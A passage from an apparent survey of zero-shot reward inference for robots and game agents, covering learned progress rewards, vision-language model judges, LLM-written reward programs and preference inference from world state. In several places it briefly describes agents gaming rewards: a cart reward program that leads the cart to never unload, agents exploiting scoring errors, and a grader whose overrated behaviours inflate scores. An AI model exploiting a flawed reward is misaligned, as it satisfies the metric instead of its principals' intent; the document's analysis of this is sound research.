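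The reward also failed on some tasks. In one recording, two robot arms picked up a sponge, passed it between them and scrubbed a plate. The reward tracked this successful attempt poorly, although Open-X contains similar instructions. Zhang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of two-armed robots in Open-X, the sponge being hidden from view and a bad camera angle. Even with a good reward, practice didn't correct the pretrained policy when it confidently did the wrong task.

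### Local demonstrations still matter

ReWiND needs no demonstration of the target task, but it needs demonstrations of other tasks in the same environment. Zhang, Luo and colleagues removed its components one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The first two columns of numbers are rank correlations on the new Meta-World tasks, and the last is the average difference in reward between neighbouring groups of rollouts.

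| Version of ReWiND | Frames of successful videos | Failed, near-successful and successful rollouts | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| No demonstrations from the target environment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| No Open-X data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| No paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

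Without local demonstrations, the reward still rises as a successful video goes on, but it hardly distinguishes success from failure, so it would give an agent little useful guidance. Similarly, in the last row, marking every frame improves the score on successful videos but worsens it on rollouts, probably because the network learns that rewards go up whatever happens.

The workshop's owner could therefore ask the cart for a delivery nobody had shown it, but only after recording about 100 demonstrations of other jobs in her own workshop. If she moved to a new building, she might well have to record them again.

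### Learning from comparisons

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) try to remove that requirement with more data and a larger network. They collected just over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM) on them.

Many of the recordings show failures, which t/T can't label. If an arm carries a cup most of the way and then drops it, it is hard to say how much progress the last frame represents. It is easy to say that a successful attempt was better. So Robometer also learns from pairs of videos. It computes a score u for the pair, and the probability that the first video is the better one is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss is

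L = −log σ(u) if the first is better, and −log(1 − σ(u)) if the second is

With u = 2, the model gives the first video a probability of 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the first video is the correct choice and 2.13 if it is not.

The pairs contrast a better attempt at a task with a worse one, the right task with a different one, or a demonstration with its rewound version. Two further losses train the model to predict progress on successful recordings and to recognise the moment of success. At test time, the model needs only one video and an instruction.

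Progress labels needed correcting first, because people often keep recording after the task is done. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended, which ranged from 70% to 100% of the way through. Without this correction, a finished task could have been labeled 0.7.

Robometer's evaluation uses recordings from three universities, none of which appear in any compared model's training data. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, measures how well a model orders failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the five-frame example, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so τ is 0.8.

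| Training | τ, new tasks in the LIBERO simulator | τ, new laboratories | Correlation with time, new laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| The same, with real failures added | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| The same again, in a larger ReWiND-style network | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The LIBERO column comes from separate models trained only on other LIBERO tasks. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 65% for progress alone and 50% for guessing. The correlation with time, in the last column, barely changes across the top three rows, so it shows almost none of this improvement.

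The bottom row is consistent with the ReWiND ablation. Without local demonstrations, a network of ReWiND's design can't rank attempts at all, even when trained on a million recordings with the same losses. The fine-tuned VLM can, which suggests that its general pretraining supplies much of what local demonstrations gave ReWiND. But pretraining isn't enough without the robot data. TOPReward, which uses an unmodified VLM to judge whether the task is complete, reached a τ of only 0.13.

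The reward model also performs better when it receives both videos together. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues scored each video separately and compared the scores afterwards, τ fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

### New rooms, familiar chores

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues guarantee that the universities' recordings are new to Robometer, but not that the tasks are. The recordings show unfamiliar rooms and camera angles, and three of the six kinds of body in them (five robots and human hands) are absent from the training data. The tasks are mostly familiar ones, such as folding a towel, stirring a pot, putting bread in an oven and moving a banana from one place to another. The training set of a million recordings covers folding, stirring and a vast amount of picking and placing, so it probably includes something close to each of these tasks.

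Simulators provide a cleaner test of new tasks. Robometer, whose training data included the 20 source tasks from the ReWiND experiments, had a correlation with time of 0.93 on the 17 Meta-World tasks from those experiments. In LIBERO, the model that scored 0.92 in the table was trained without demonstrations of the test tasks. Agents that used its rewards learned to close a drawer and a microwave with a quarter to a half of the practice they needed with a success signal alone. In both cases, the training data included other tasks in the same simulator, so only the tasks were new.

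On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70%. Unlike ReWiND, Robometer detected when each attempt or stage had succeeded, and a person only reset the scene. With RoboReward, another reward model, the policy reached 55% on the bowl task and 20% on the corn task, largely because RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for moving the wrong object.

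The wording of the instruction can limit how well Robometer tracks progress on a long task. For "make coffee", its progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell during a successful attempt. When the instruction spelled out the steps, such as inserting the pod and closing the lid, the estimate rose steadily. But this requires the user to supply steps that the model would otherwise have to infer from general knowledge.

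Fine-tuning on data from the target setting also helps. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer scored a τ of 0.44 before fine-tuning and about 0.80 after fine-tuning on recordings from that collection. Fine-tuning the original VLM on the same recordings gave only 0.10, so Robometer's earlier training on the million recordings contributed to its higher score.

### Subtasks and single frames

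*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, a method in which the user first divides each demonstration into subtasks and gives each a short text description, such as reaching for a door handle and then pulling the door. REDS trains the reward to track the number of subtasks completed, without fixing its scale, and to rise within each subtask. While the agent practices, REDS finds the subtask text that best matches the recent video and computes the reward for that subtask.

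Kim, Heo and colleagues trained REDS on opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer, then used it unchanged to train agents on two new tasks. The first, closing a door, combines a familiar object with a familiar kind of movement. The second, closing a window, applies that movement to an object REDS had never seen. On both, the agents did about as well as agents whose reward model had trained on the target task, or better. The result is clear, but it covers only two tasks and depends on someone writing subtask texts for each one. The researchers claim only that the method works for unseen tasks that share properties with the training tasks.

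In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a larger VLM on recordings from 24 sources. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, another judges whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. They then used each version to refine a policy in ManiSkill3, a simulator that is not among the 24 sources. All three improved the policy's average success rate, and the progress version helped most. The policy had already learned by imitation, so the experiment shows that such a reward can improve a robot that has some skill, which is easier than teaching it from a sentence alone.

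The estimates behind this improvement are rough. On test frames, the progress version was off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the VLM before training. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames are, a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by only 0.27. The trained model still helped the robot learn because its answers, unlike a constant answer, carry some information about which states are better.

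### The degree of novelty these results cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns new combinations of familiar parts. LC-RL combined known objects with known locations. ReWiND and REDS handled variants and opposites of movements from training, and REDS extended one of these movements to a new object. Robometer added new rooms and new robots, a substantial advance over ReWiND, but its chores were mostly of a familiar kind. None of these experiments tests a target task whose reward depends on something that never affected reward in the source tasks.

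The labeling method is a reason to expect trouble there. If the instruction is to move a cup without waking anyone, a noisy demonstration and a quiet one both get labels of t/T, so noise has no effect on the reward the network learns. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that. Ranking quiet attempts above noisy ones could, but Robometer's pairs differ in success, in task or in the direction of time. One of its test tasks was to put a computer mouse somewhere while avoiding another object. However, the τ of 0.57 for that laboratory combines this task with ordinary picking, folding and stirring, so it doesn't show whether the model's rewards reflected the condition.

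Measuring progress also requires a task with an end, which Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles lack. A progress model trained on a ten-minute recording of careful driving would learn that driving gets better as time passes. Ordinary IRL handles such tasks easily because it infers which features the driver seeks or avoids at every moment. Of the systems here, only LC-RL and Zhou and Small's method use IRL, and Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL only on tasks with a destination.

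## Getting rewards from pretrained models without reward training

Robometer took a million recordings to train, although much of its ability seems to come from the VLM it started with. Other methods skip this training and compute a reward from the outputs of an unchanged pretrained model. The reward can be the model's score for images or videos of the task, a program the model writes, or the probabilities it assigns to text. The user doesn't have to record any source tasks, and the reward prior is what the model learned in pretraining.

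### Comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP, released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training on captioned pictures makes the two encoders give similar vectors to a picture and its caption. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a reward with no further training. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the instruction, u, and the vector for a picture of the state, v:

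R(s) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike a progress reward, a similarity score suits a task with no end, such as holding a pose. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, each specified by a short description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". An attempt succeeded if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

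The robot learned five of the poses perfectly, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing.

Success also depended on the graphics. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used the same kind of reward to train a single agent on thousands of written goals.

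### Putting shuffled frames in order

A single image doesn't show what happened before it, so later methods give the model a video. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a VLM to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that when the frames are in order, the VLM tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows. ReWiND trains on rewound videos to prevent the same shortcut, but GVL has to prevent it without training.

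GVL gives a VLM (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments) the instruction, the first frame of a video and 30 frames in random order, and the VLM estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each shuffled frame. The first frame is needed as an anchor because many videos look just as plausible backwards. The VLM also has access to all the frames and its own earlier answers, which keeps the estimates consistent. On one collection of robot recordings, GVL's estimates had a rank correlation with time of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM was given one frame at a time.

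On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, GVL's median correlation was only 0.12. GVL also needs the complete video before it can shuffle the frames, so it can score an attempt only after the attempt has ended.

### The probability of "True"

GVL works much worse with open VLMs than with Gemini. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understand the videos well enough but are bad at writing numbers. Their method therefore doesn't ask for a number. It shows the VLM the video so far, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is

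r_t = log P( "True" | video up to time t, statement )

The VLM outputs a probability for each possible next word, so it doesn't have to write anything. If the probability of "True" rises from 1% to 50% during an attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

Chen and colleagues also tried a variant that measures the probability of the instruction itself given the video. It did worse, and they suggest this is because an apple in the picture makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

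They collected 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks on four kinds of robot and tested progress estimates on them. The Open-X column uses 33 public datasets. Both columns give the estimates' rank correlation with time.

| Method | Model | New recordings | Open-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.864 | 0.890 |
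| GVL | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| Robometer | Its own trained model | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 0.430 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 0.572 |

On the same open model, TOPReward did about three times as well as GVL, and it also beat the trained Robometer. On Gemini, it did worse than GVL. Chen and colleagues think this may be because Gemini's interface imposes a chat format, which presents every input as a message to be answered. Adding a chat format to the smaller Qwen model cut its correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 on three of the robots. That is close to Gemini's 0.430, which makes the explanation plausible. It also means that the quality of the reward can depend heavily on how the input is formatted.

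Chen and colleagues checked whether their score depends on the instruction, because a score that rises during every video would also correlate with time. For 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The instruction therefore has a large effect, but 19% is surprisingly low for a task the robot has just completed. The differences between scores seem more trustworthy than their absolute level.

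In a second check, they scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the table of scores so that every row and column summed to 1. The correct instruction's share averaged 0.42 with TOPReward and 0.15 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 by chance.

Published results conflict on how well TOPReward tells success from failure. In the Robometer evaluation, it ranked attempts little better than chance. Chen and colleagues tested it on 150 successes and 129 failures, and it gave the success the higher score in 94% of pairs with the smaller Qwen model and 97% with the larger one. Robometer scored 93%. For this test, they used a special score that combined the rise in the probability of "True" over the video with a separate yes-or-no question at the end. Each group's method did better on that group's own recordings, so an independent comparison would be more informative than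 either result.

Chen and colleagues also used TOPReward to improve behavioural cloning. They collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks and gave more weight to the steps where the reward rose. A step that raises the probability of "True" from 1% to 50% gets double the normal weight, and one that reverses this gets a little under half. Average performance, with credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 48% to 68%. However, the policy had demonstrations of every target task, and no agent in these experiments learned a task from TOPReward by trial and error.

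### Gemini as a judge in unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that learned from a pretrained model's scores. The agent plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Its designers trained it on human play in several games and held out others, including ASKA, a Viking survival game. In ASKA, the agent attempted tasks such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire, and a separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

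Gemini's instructions contained a rubric covering whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. At first, the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

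The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Gemini model that provided the rewards also graded the results. If that model overrates some behaviour, training will produce more of it and raise the scores even if the agent gets no better at the tasks. In a better test, people gave instructions to a version of the agent that had also practised tasks invented by another Gemini model, and watched how far it got in the game. It built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original SIMA 2. The agent had therefore learned something useful from the scores, although one playthrough doesn't measure how often the scores were wrong.

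### Writing the reward as a program

A language model can also write a reward function as code. *Eureka* (2023) gives the model a task description and the simulator's source code, which contains the names of the available variables, such as object positions. The model writes a batch of candidate reward programs, and an agent trains on each. A fitness function, which someone has to supply, scores the trained agents. The language model then receives the best program with a summary of how training on it went, and writes the next batch.

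Suppose a candidate reward program for the workshop cart gives 1 for every step that the crate is on board and 50 for unloading it at the loading dock, which ends the attempt. The trip takes 10 steps and an attempt lasts at most 100. Delivering the crate gives a total reward of 60, while driving around with it gives 100, so the trained cart never unloads. The fitness function, which counts deliveries, returns zero. The summary would show a high reward for carrying and none for unloading, and the next program might raise the unloading bonus above 90 so that delivery gives more.

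According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, also from 2023, gives the language model a compact description of the environment and revises the reward program using human feedback. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

Only Eureka's first batch of reward programs is zero-shot, because it depends only on the instruction and the simulator's code. These programs are in effect samples from the language model's reward prior, but they may not run, and those that do can be far from optimal. Every later batch depends on the fitness function, which means someone has already defined a measure of performance, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out. A function that counts delivered crates, for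 example, is already a reward function, though one that is hard to learn from. Eureka's search mostly turns a known goal into a reward that an agent can learn from quickly, which is valuable but is a different problem from inferring the goal.

The search also takes a lot of training. Eureka usually tries 16 candidates per batch, and *MLREF* (2026) puts its total at 80 training runs per task. In the MLREF experiments, each run lasts 3,000 epochs and training a final policy on the finished reward takes 20,000, so 80 runs take 12 times as long as the final training. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but on a real robot, even at an hour per run, it would take more than three days of continuous practice, with someone there to reset the scene.

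Most of the successors try to search better within such a budget:

- **R\*** (2025) creates a quarter of each batch by moving a component from one saved reward program into another, without calling the language model.
- **ROSKA** (2025) starts each agent from a blend of the previous best policy and random weights, so that it doesn't have to learn everything again.
- **RF-Agent** (2026) arranges the programs in a tree and decides which branch to develop further, as game-playing programs do with moves.
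- **MLREF** reuses parts of rewards from a pool of modules, with about 80 training runs in total.
- **R²E** (2026) gives the language model different roles, some for exploring new ideas and some for refining good ones.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers the first two, while *RF-Agent* (2026) and *R^2E* (2026) present their own methods. A stronger language model doesn't remove the need for a fitness signal. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates, and still fed task evaluation results back to the model after each round.

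A few methods don't use a fitness function, which brings them closer to zero-shot IRL. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one for a racing agent. It trains only the candidates most consistent with earlier preferences. Another method scores frames from each agent's rollouts against a list of subtasks and keeps the reward with the best average score. In principle, a user with no feedback could put the first batch of programs on a common scale and use the mean reward.

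Rewards written as code can penalize things that never mattered in any recorded task, which is a clear advantage over progress rewards. For "move the cup without waking anyone", a language model can write a program that subtracts a penalty for noise. But the program needs a variable for noise, and many simulators don't compute sound. Zhang and colleagues note that the variables these programs need are usually available only in simulators and specially instrumented settings. In an ordinary kitchen, a program would need another model to estimate them from sensors.

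### A reward inside next-token prediction

None of these methods has a guarantee like that of ordinary IRL. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models do have such a guarantee, because their ordinary training is already a form of IRL.

The argument treats writing as an MDP. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. Transitions are deterministic. The experts are the people who wrote the training text, and the demonstrations are what they wrote.

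One established form of IRL looks for a function Q(s, a), the expected return from choosing a in state s for an agent whose choices are somewhat random. The parameter α sets the amount of randomness, and the value of a state is V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summed over all possible tokens. The method chooses the Q that maximises the sum of

Q(s, a) − V(s)

over all the experts' choices. If the policy picks tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), this difference equals α log π(a|s). So the best Q is the one that gives the training text the highest probability, which is also the aim of next-token prediction. A language model computes a score called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities in the same way. Its logits are therefore already a solution for Q, and the reward follows:

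r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula for a noisy expert, without discounting. Shaping again leaves V undetermined, but over a complete response its terms cancel except for the first, which is the same for every response to a given prompt:

R(response) = α log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The reward thus ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues note that responses common in the training data get higher rewards. Wording and length therefore also affect the reward. A response of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a log-probability of −6.9. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a log-probability of −10.5, so it gets a lower reward even though each of its tokens is more likely.

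*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) linked the training objective of language models to that of IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proved that the two objectives are equivalent for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on chosen examples of good responses.

The equivalence needs few assumptions, but the claim that the reward is a good one needs more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the conditions, and much of the text on the internet is far from optimal for people's purposes. Li and colleagues also bound how much the reward's preferences between two responses can differ from the experts' true preferences. The bound is αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the model's largest error in any log-probability. With α = 1 and 1,000 tokens, keeping the difference below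 5 percentage points requires every probability to be accurate to within about one part in 10,000, which no one can check for a real model.

A second theorem bounds how far a model trained on its own reward can fall short of the expert. This bound grows in proportion to H, while the original model's grows with H². Because these are only upper limits, they don't guarantee that the trained model is better in a particular case. The formula for R suggests that such training makes the model give its most probable response to a prompt more often, since that response has the highest reward. This helps if the model's most probable responses are better than its average ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the process gains nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward.

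Their experiments are encouraging within these limits. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the reward from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 70.2% of the time. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best other method without training scored 64.6%. The untrained reward was strongest on chat and weaker than the best trained models on mathematics, code and safety. The Qwen model had been instruction-tuned, so its own training went beyond raw text. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning with this kind of reward raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

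A written instruction can change the reward, which makes this approach relevant to new tasks. With a prompt for academic users, the model picked the preferred response for 77% of academic questions and 53% of entertainment questions. With a prompt for entertainment, it did so for 30% of academic questions and 72% of entertainment questions.

The theory also covers TOPReward, at least formally. Li and colleagues show that asking a model whether an answer is correct and taking the probability of "Yes" is a special case of their formula, with a response one token long. TOPReward does the same with "True". But the experts in this case are the people who wrote the text that taught the VLM to answer such questions. The guarantee only concerns imitating their answers, so it doesn't cover how well a robot performs a task such as folding a towel.

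### Demonstrations in the prompt

Changing the prompt can improve many of these rewards without changing the model. When Ma and colleagues added one demonstration of the same task to GVL's prompt, with the correct percentage for each frame, the median correlation on the two-armed tasks rose from 0.12 to 0.37. The share of videos with a positive correlation rose from just over 60% to 90%. Even without training, this is a few-shot method because the model receives a demonstration of the target task.

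A demonstration from a person instead of a robot also helped, and the same applies to it. Examples from other tasks helped too, and the method remains zero-shot when it uses them.

| What shaped the prompt | Is the reward still zero-shot? |
|---|---|
| GVL with an instruction only | Yes |
| GVL with a demonstration of another task | Yes |
| GVL with a robot's or person's demonstration of the target task | No |
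| The choice of "True" for TOPReward, from comparing successful and failed attempts | Yes, if the attempts were at other tasks |
| SIMA 2's rubric, adjusted to agree with people's preferences between recorded attempts | Yes, if the attempts were at other tasks |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because the final prompt contains no examples. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because it separated successes from failures better than other words did, and the SIMA Team adjusted its rubric using a small set of human comparisons. Both choices carry far less information than a demonstration, but if the data came from the target tasks, the published results would be somewhat better than a user could expect on a new task.

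### Is it zero-shot if the model has already seen the task?

A pretrained model's training data may already include the target task. For example, a VLM may have trained on many of the internet's videos of people folding towels.

The case for still calling the reward zero-shot is that nobody had to demonstrate the task to get it. The workshop owner only has to type an instruction, whether or not the model once saw something similar. Most of the pretraining data also lack the actions that IRL normally uses. A captioned photograph of someone kneeling shows a result without the actions that led to it, and a video of human hands doesn't contain motor commands for a robot arm. Source tasks in ordinary zero-shot IRL can also closely resemble the target, and few people object to calling a reward zero-shot when it was trained on opening drawers and works on closing them.

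The definition of zero-shot IRL excludes all expert demonstrations, including those the user didn't collect. A photograph of the finished result also reveals the goal, even without the actions. The objection to calling a method zero-shot is strongest for Li and colleagues' reward, because their derivation treats the training text as the expert demonstrations. If that text includes worked solutions to the target problem, extracting the reward is ordinary IRL with a very large dataset. A high score on a public mathematics benchmark then doesn't show whether the reward would score a good answer highly when no solution to the problem has been published.

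The term "zero-shot" fairly describes what the user has to supply, but it isn't evidence that the model can infer rewards for tasks absent from its training. Testing this ability requires tasks new to the model, and the existing tests only partly meet this requirement. Chen and colleagues collected their own recordings, and the smaller Qwen model did better on these than on the public Open-X data, so it probably hadn't just memorised the videos. The tasks are familiar, though, such as folding a towel or stacking cubes. The SIMA Team chose the game ASKA partly because it was recent, released in early access in June 2024, and chose Minecraft as a contrasting test because so much has been published about it. But ASKA's players may still have posted videos in time for Gemini's training, and gathering berries is much the same in any survival game.

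A cleaner test would use an invented rule as well as an invented setting. The owner could ask for crates with a blue label to go to the skip on wet days and to the paint booth otherwise, then compare the model's scores with the true outcomes. Pretraining data can't contain demonstrations of a rule she has just made up. The same is true of many things people want from a robot in their home or workshop, where the right place for a crate depends on the owner and the model can learn it only from her instruction.

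## Using generated behaviour, the state of the world or trial outcomes

Researchers have tried three substitutes for demonstrations, each of which could give the cart evidence of what its owner wants beyond her instruction. A video generator can turn the instruction into an imagined delivery for the cart to copy. The cart can infer what people in the workshop have cared about from the state of the room, such as a stack of paint tins that nobody has knocked over. It can also attempt deliveries and have someone tell it which ones succeeded.

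### Imagining a demonstration

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, turn an instruction into behaviour in about 25 seconds by way of a generated video. Their agent first explores a simulated environment, mostly at random, and records millions of steps. From these recordings it learns policies for a wide range of rewards, as in zero-shot reinforcement learning. A small video generator trains on the same recordings. Nobody has to label them, because an existing encoder, similar to CLIP but for videos, connects the generator to language. A new instruction then goes through three steps, which Sikchi and colleagues call "imagine", "project" and "imitate":

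1. The generator produces a video of the agent carrying out the instruction.
2. For each frame, a search finds the most similar moment in the agent's recordings and takes the agent's real state at that moment. The search also compares the preceding frames, since one picture doesn't show speed.
3. The agent averages its learned features φ over these states and uses the result as the z that selects one of its policies.

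The third step doesn't compute a reward, but its derivation starts from one. Let ρ_E(s) be the share of time that the imagined behaviour spends in state s, and ρ(s) that state's share of the recordings. Sikchi and colleagues prove that an agent can match the imagined behaviour more closely by staying near the recorded behaviour while earning a high return under

r(s) = log( ρ_E(s) / ρ(s) )

Suppose the cart spent 50% of its exploration at the shelf, 40% in the aisle and 10% at the bench, while the imagined delivery spends 10%, 20% and 70% of its time in the same places. The rewards are −1.6 for the shelf, −0.7 for the aisle and 1.9 for the bench. In practice, Sikchi and colleagues use the ratio without the logarithm, because they can then find the best z by averaging the features, without computing the reward.

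RLZero therefore outputs only a policy, and the reward behind it would be a poor substitute for the owner's. If the cart had spent 70% of its exploration at the bench, the reward for being there would be zero, even though the owner wanted the same thing. Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation is safer than maximising a VLM's score, since an agent can exploit errors in a score but only one distribution of states matches the video. This is true of exact matching, but their practical version drops the requirement to stay near the recorded behaviour, and a cart that only maximised the ratio would spend all its time at the bench instead of 70%.

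RLZero was tested on 25 instructions, such as "strut like a horse" and "handstand", across four simulated bodies. GPT-4o judged whether videos of RLZero or of a policy trained on image-text similarity fitted the instruction better. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons (83.2%). GenRL, which also generates a video but trains a new policy for every instruction, won 96 (76.8%) and needed three to five hours per instruction. Policies trained on similarity scores with other algorithms won between 40% and 51%.

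RLZero's speed is a clear advantage, but its lead of eight comparisons over GenRL is small. Sikchi and colleagues also chose the instructions partly for what the video generator could plausibly produce, so 83.2% is probably higher than an ordinary user would see.

Every step can introduce errors. The generator has only 43 million parameters, is sensitive to wording and failed on requests as simple as a kick or a raised hand. The search sometimes matches the background instead of the body, and it can confuse the walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same. It is also limited to states the agent has already visited. Averaging the features then discards the order of the states, so a wave followed by a bow would select much the same policy as a bow followed by a wave.

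The user can watch the imagined video and spot a mistake before the robot moves. The video also seems to improve the result. When Sikchi and colleagues trained a network to map the instruction directly to z, without the video, the win rate on the walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

RLZero can also skip the first step and copy the behaviour in an existing video. On 17 clips from YouTube and video generators, it won 80% of comparisons with another imitation method on a two-dimensional humanoid and 100% on a three-dimensional one. A YouTube clip of someone doing the task is a demonstration, though, so only the generated clips count as zero-shot.

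### From an imagined video to a reward

Other methods turn the generated video into a reward for training an agent. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two measurements together. The first is the similarity between the agent's recent frames and the whole generated video. For the second, CLIP picks the frame that best fits the instruction, and another network estimates how likely the agent is to reach it after its current action. On a simulated task of placing an object on a shelf, this raised the average return from 154 to 814. However, Wang and colleagues added their reward to the simulator's own detailed one, so the result shows that a generated video can speed up learning of a known task, but not that it can define a new one.

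*RARM* (2026) presents a progress reward that normally needs one reference demonstration of each new task, and tests replacing that demonstration with a generated video. The generator, SeeDance 2.0, receives only a picture of the scene and an instruction.

A single generated video also contains details that don't matter. *CASTER* (2026) therefore uses several videos to identify the features critical to the task, and gives them more weight when it optimises the robot's movements in a simulated copy of the scene. If the cart takes a different route in each of five videos but always leaves the crate at the dock, probably only the destination matters.

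Generating several videos also helps when an instruction is ambiguous. A generator's only information about the owner is her instruction and its own training data, so each video is one guess at what she means. Suppose "Take it outside" means the loading dock two thirds of the time and the scrap skip one third of the time, and the generator's videos show the two places in the same proportions. A cart that copies a single video goes to the right place with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%. A cart that generates many videos and goes where most of them end succeeds 67% of the time, the same as with the reward prior alone.

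### Reading preferences from the state of the world

The owner's surroundings can reveal things about her that no generator could know. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. Their learner sees a single state, s₀, in which a robot begins work. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for T steps, and looks for the reward weights θ that make s₀ most likely:

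p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to s₀. The probability of a past is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probabilities of Alice's actions and the transitions that followed them. Alice is a noisy expert, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and her reward is a weighted sum of known features. To improve θ, the learner treats each possible past as a demonstration and computes its ordinary IRL gradient, then averages these gradients, weighting each by the probability of that past given s₀ and the current θ.

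Suppose a vase stands on the direct route to a door, and walking around it costs Alice 1 unit of reward. Breaking the vase might cost her 3 units, cost nothing or please her by 3 units, and the learner initially considers these equally likely. If the probability of each route grows exponentially with its reward, an unbroken vase leads to these conclusions:

| What Alice wants | Chance that she walks around the vase | Probability after one trip | Probability after five trips |
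|---|---|---|---|
| The vase intact | 88% | 75% | 99.7% |
| Doesn't care | 27% | 23% | 0.3% |
| The vase broken | 2% | 2% | about 0% |

The inference works because keeping the vase intact takes effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that the inferred reward need not favour dusty vases, because a vase gathers dust whatever Alice wants.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the robot knew the transition probabilities. They gave the robot an incomplete reward, and the robot added the reward it had inferred from s₀. The table compares this approach with following the stated reward alone and with two general penalties for side effects.

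| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for making states unreachable | Reward inferred from s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
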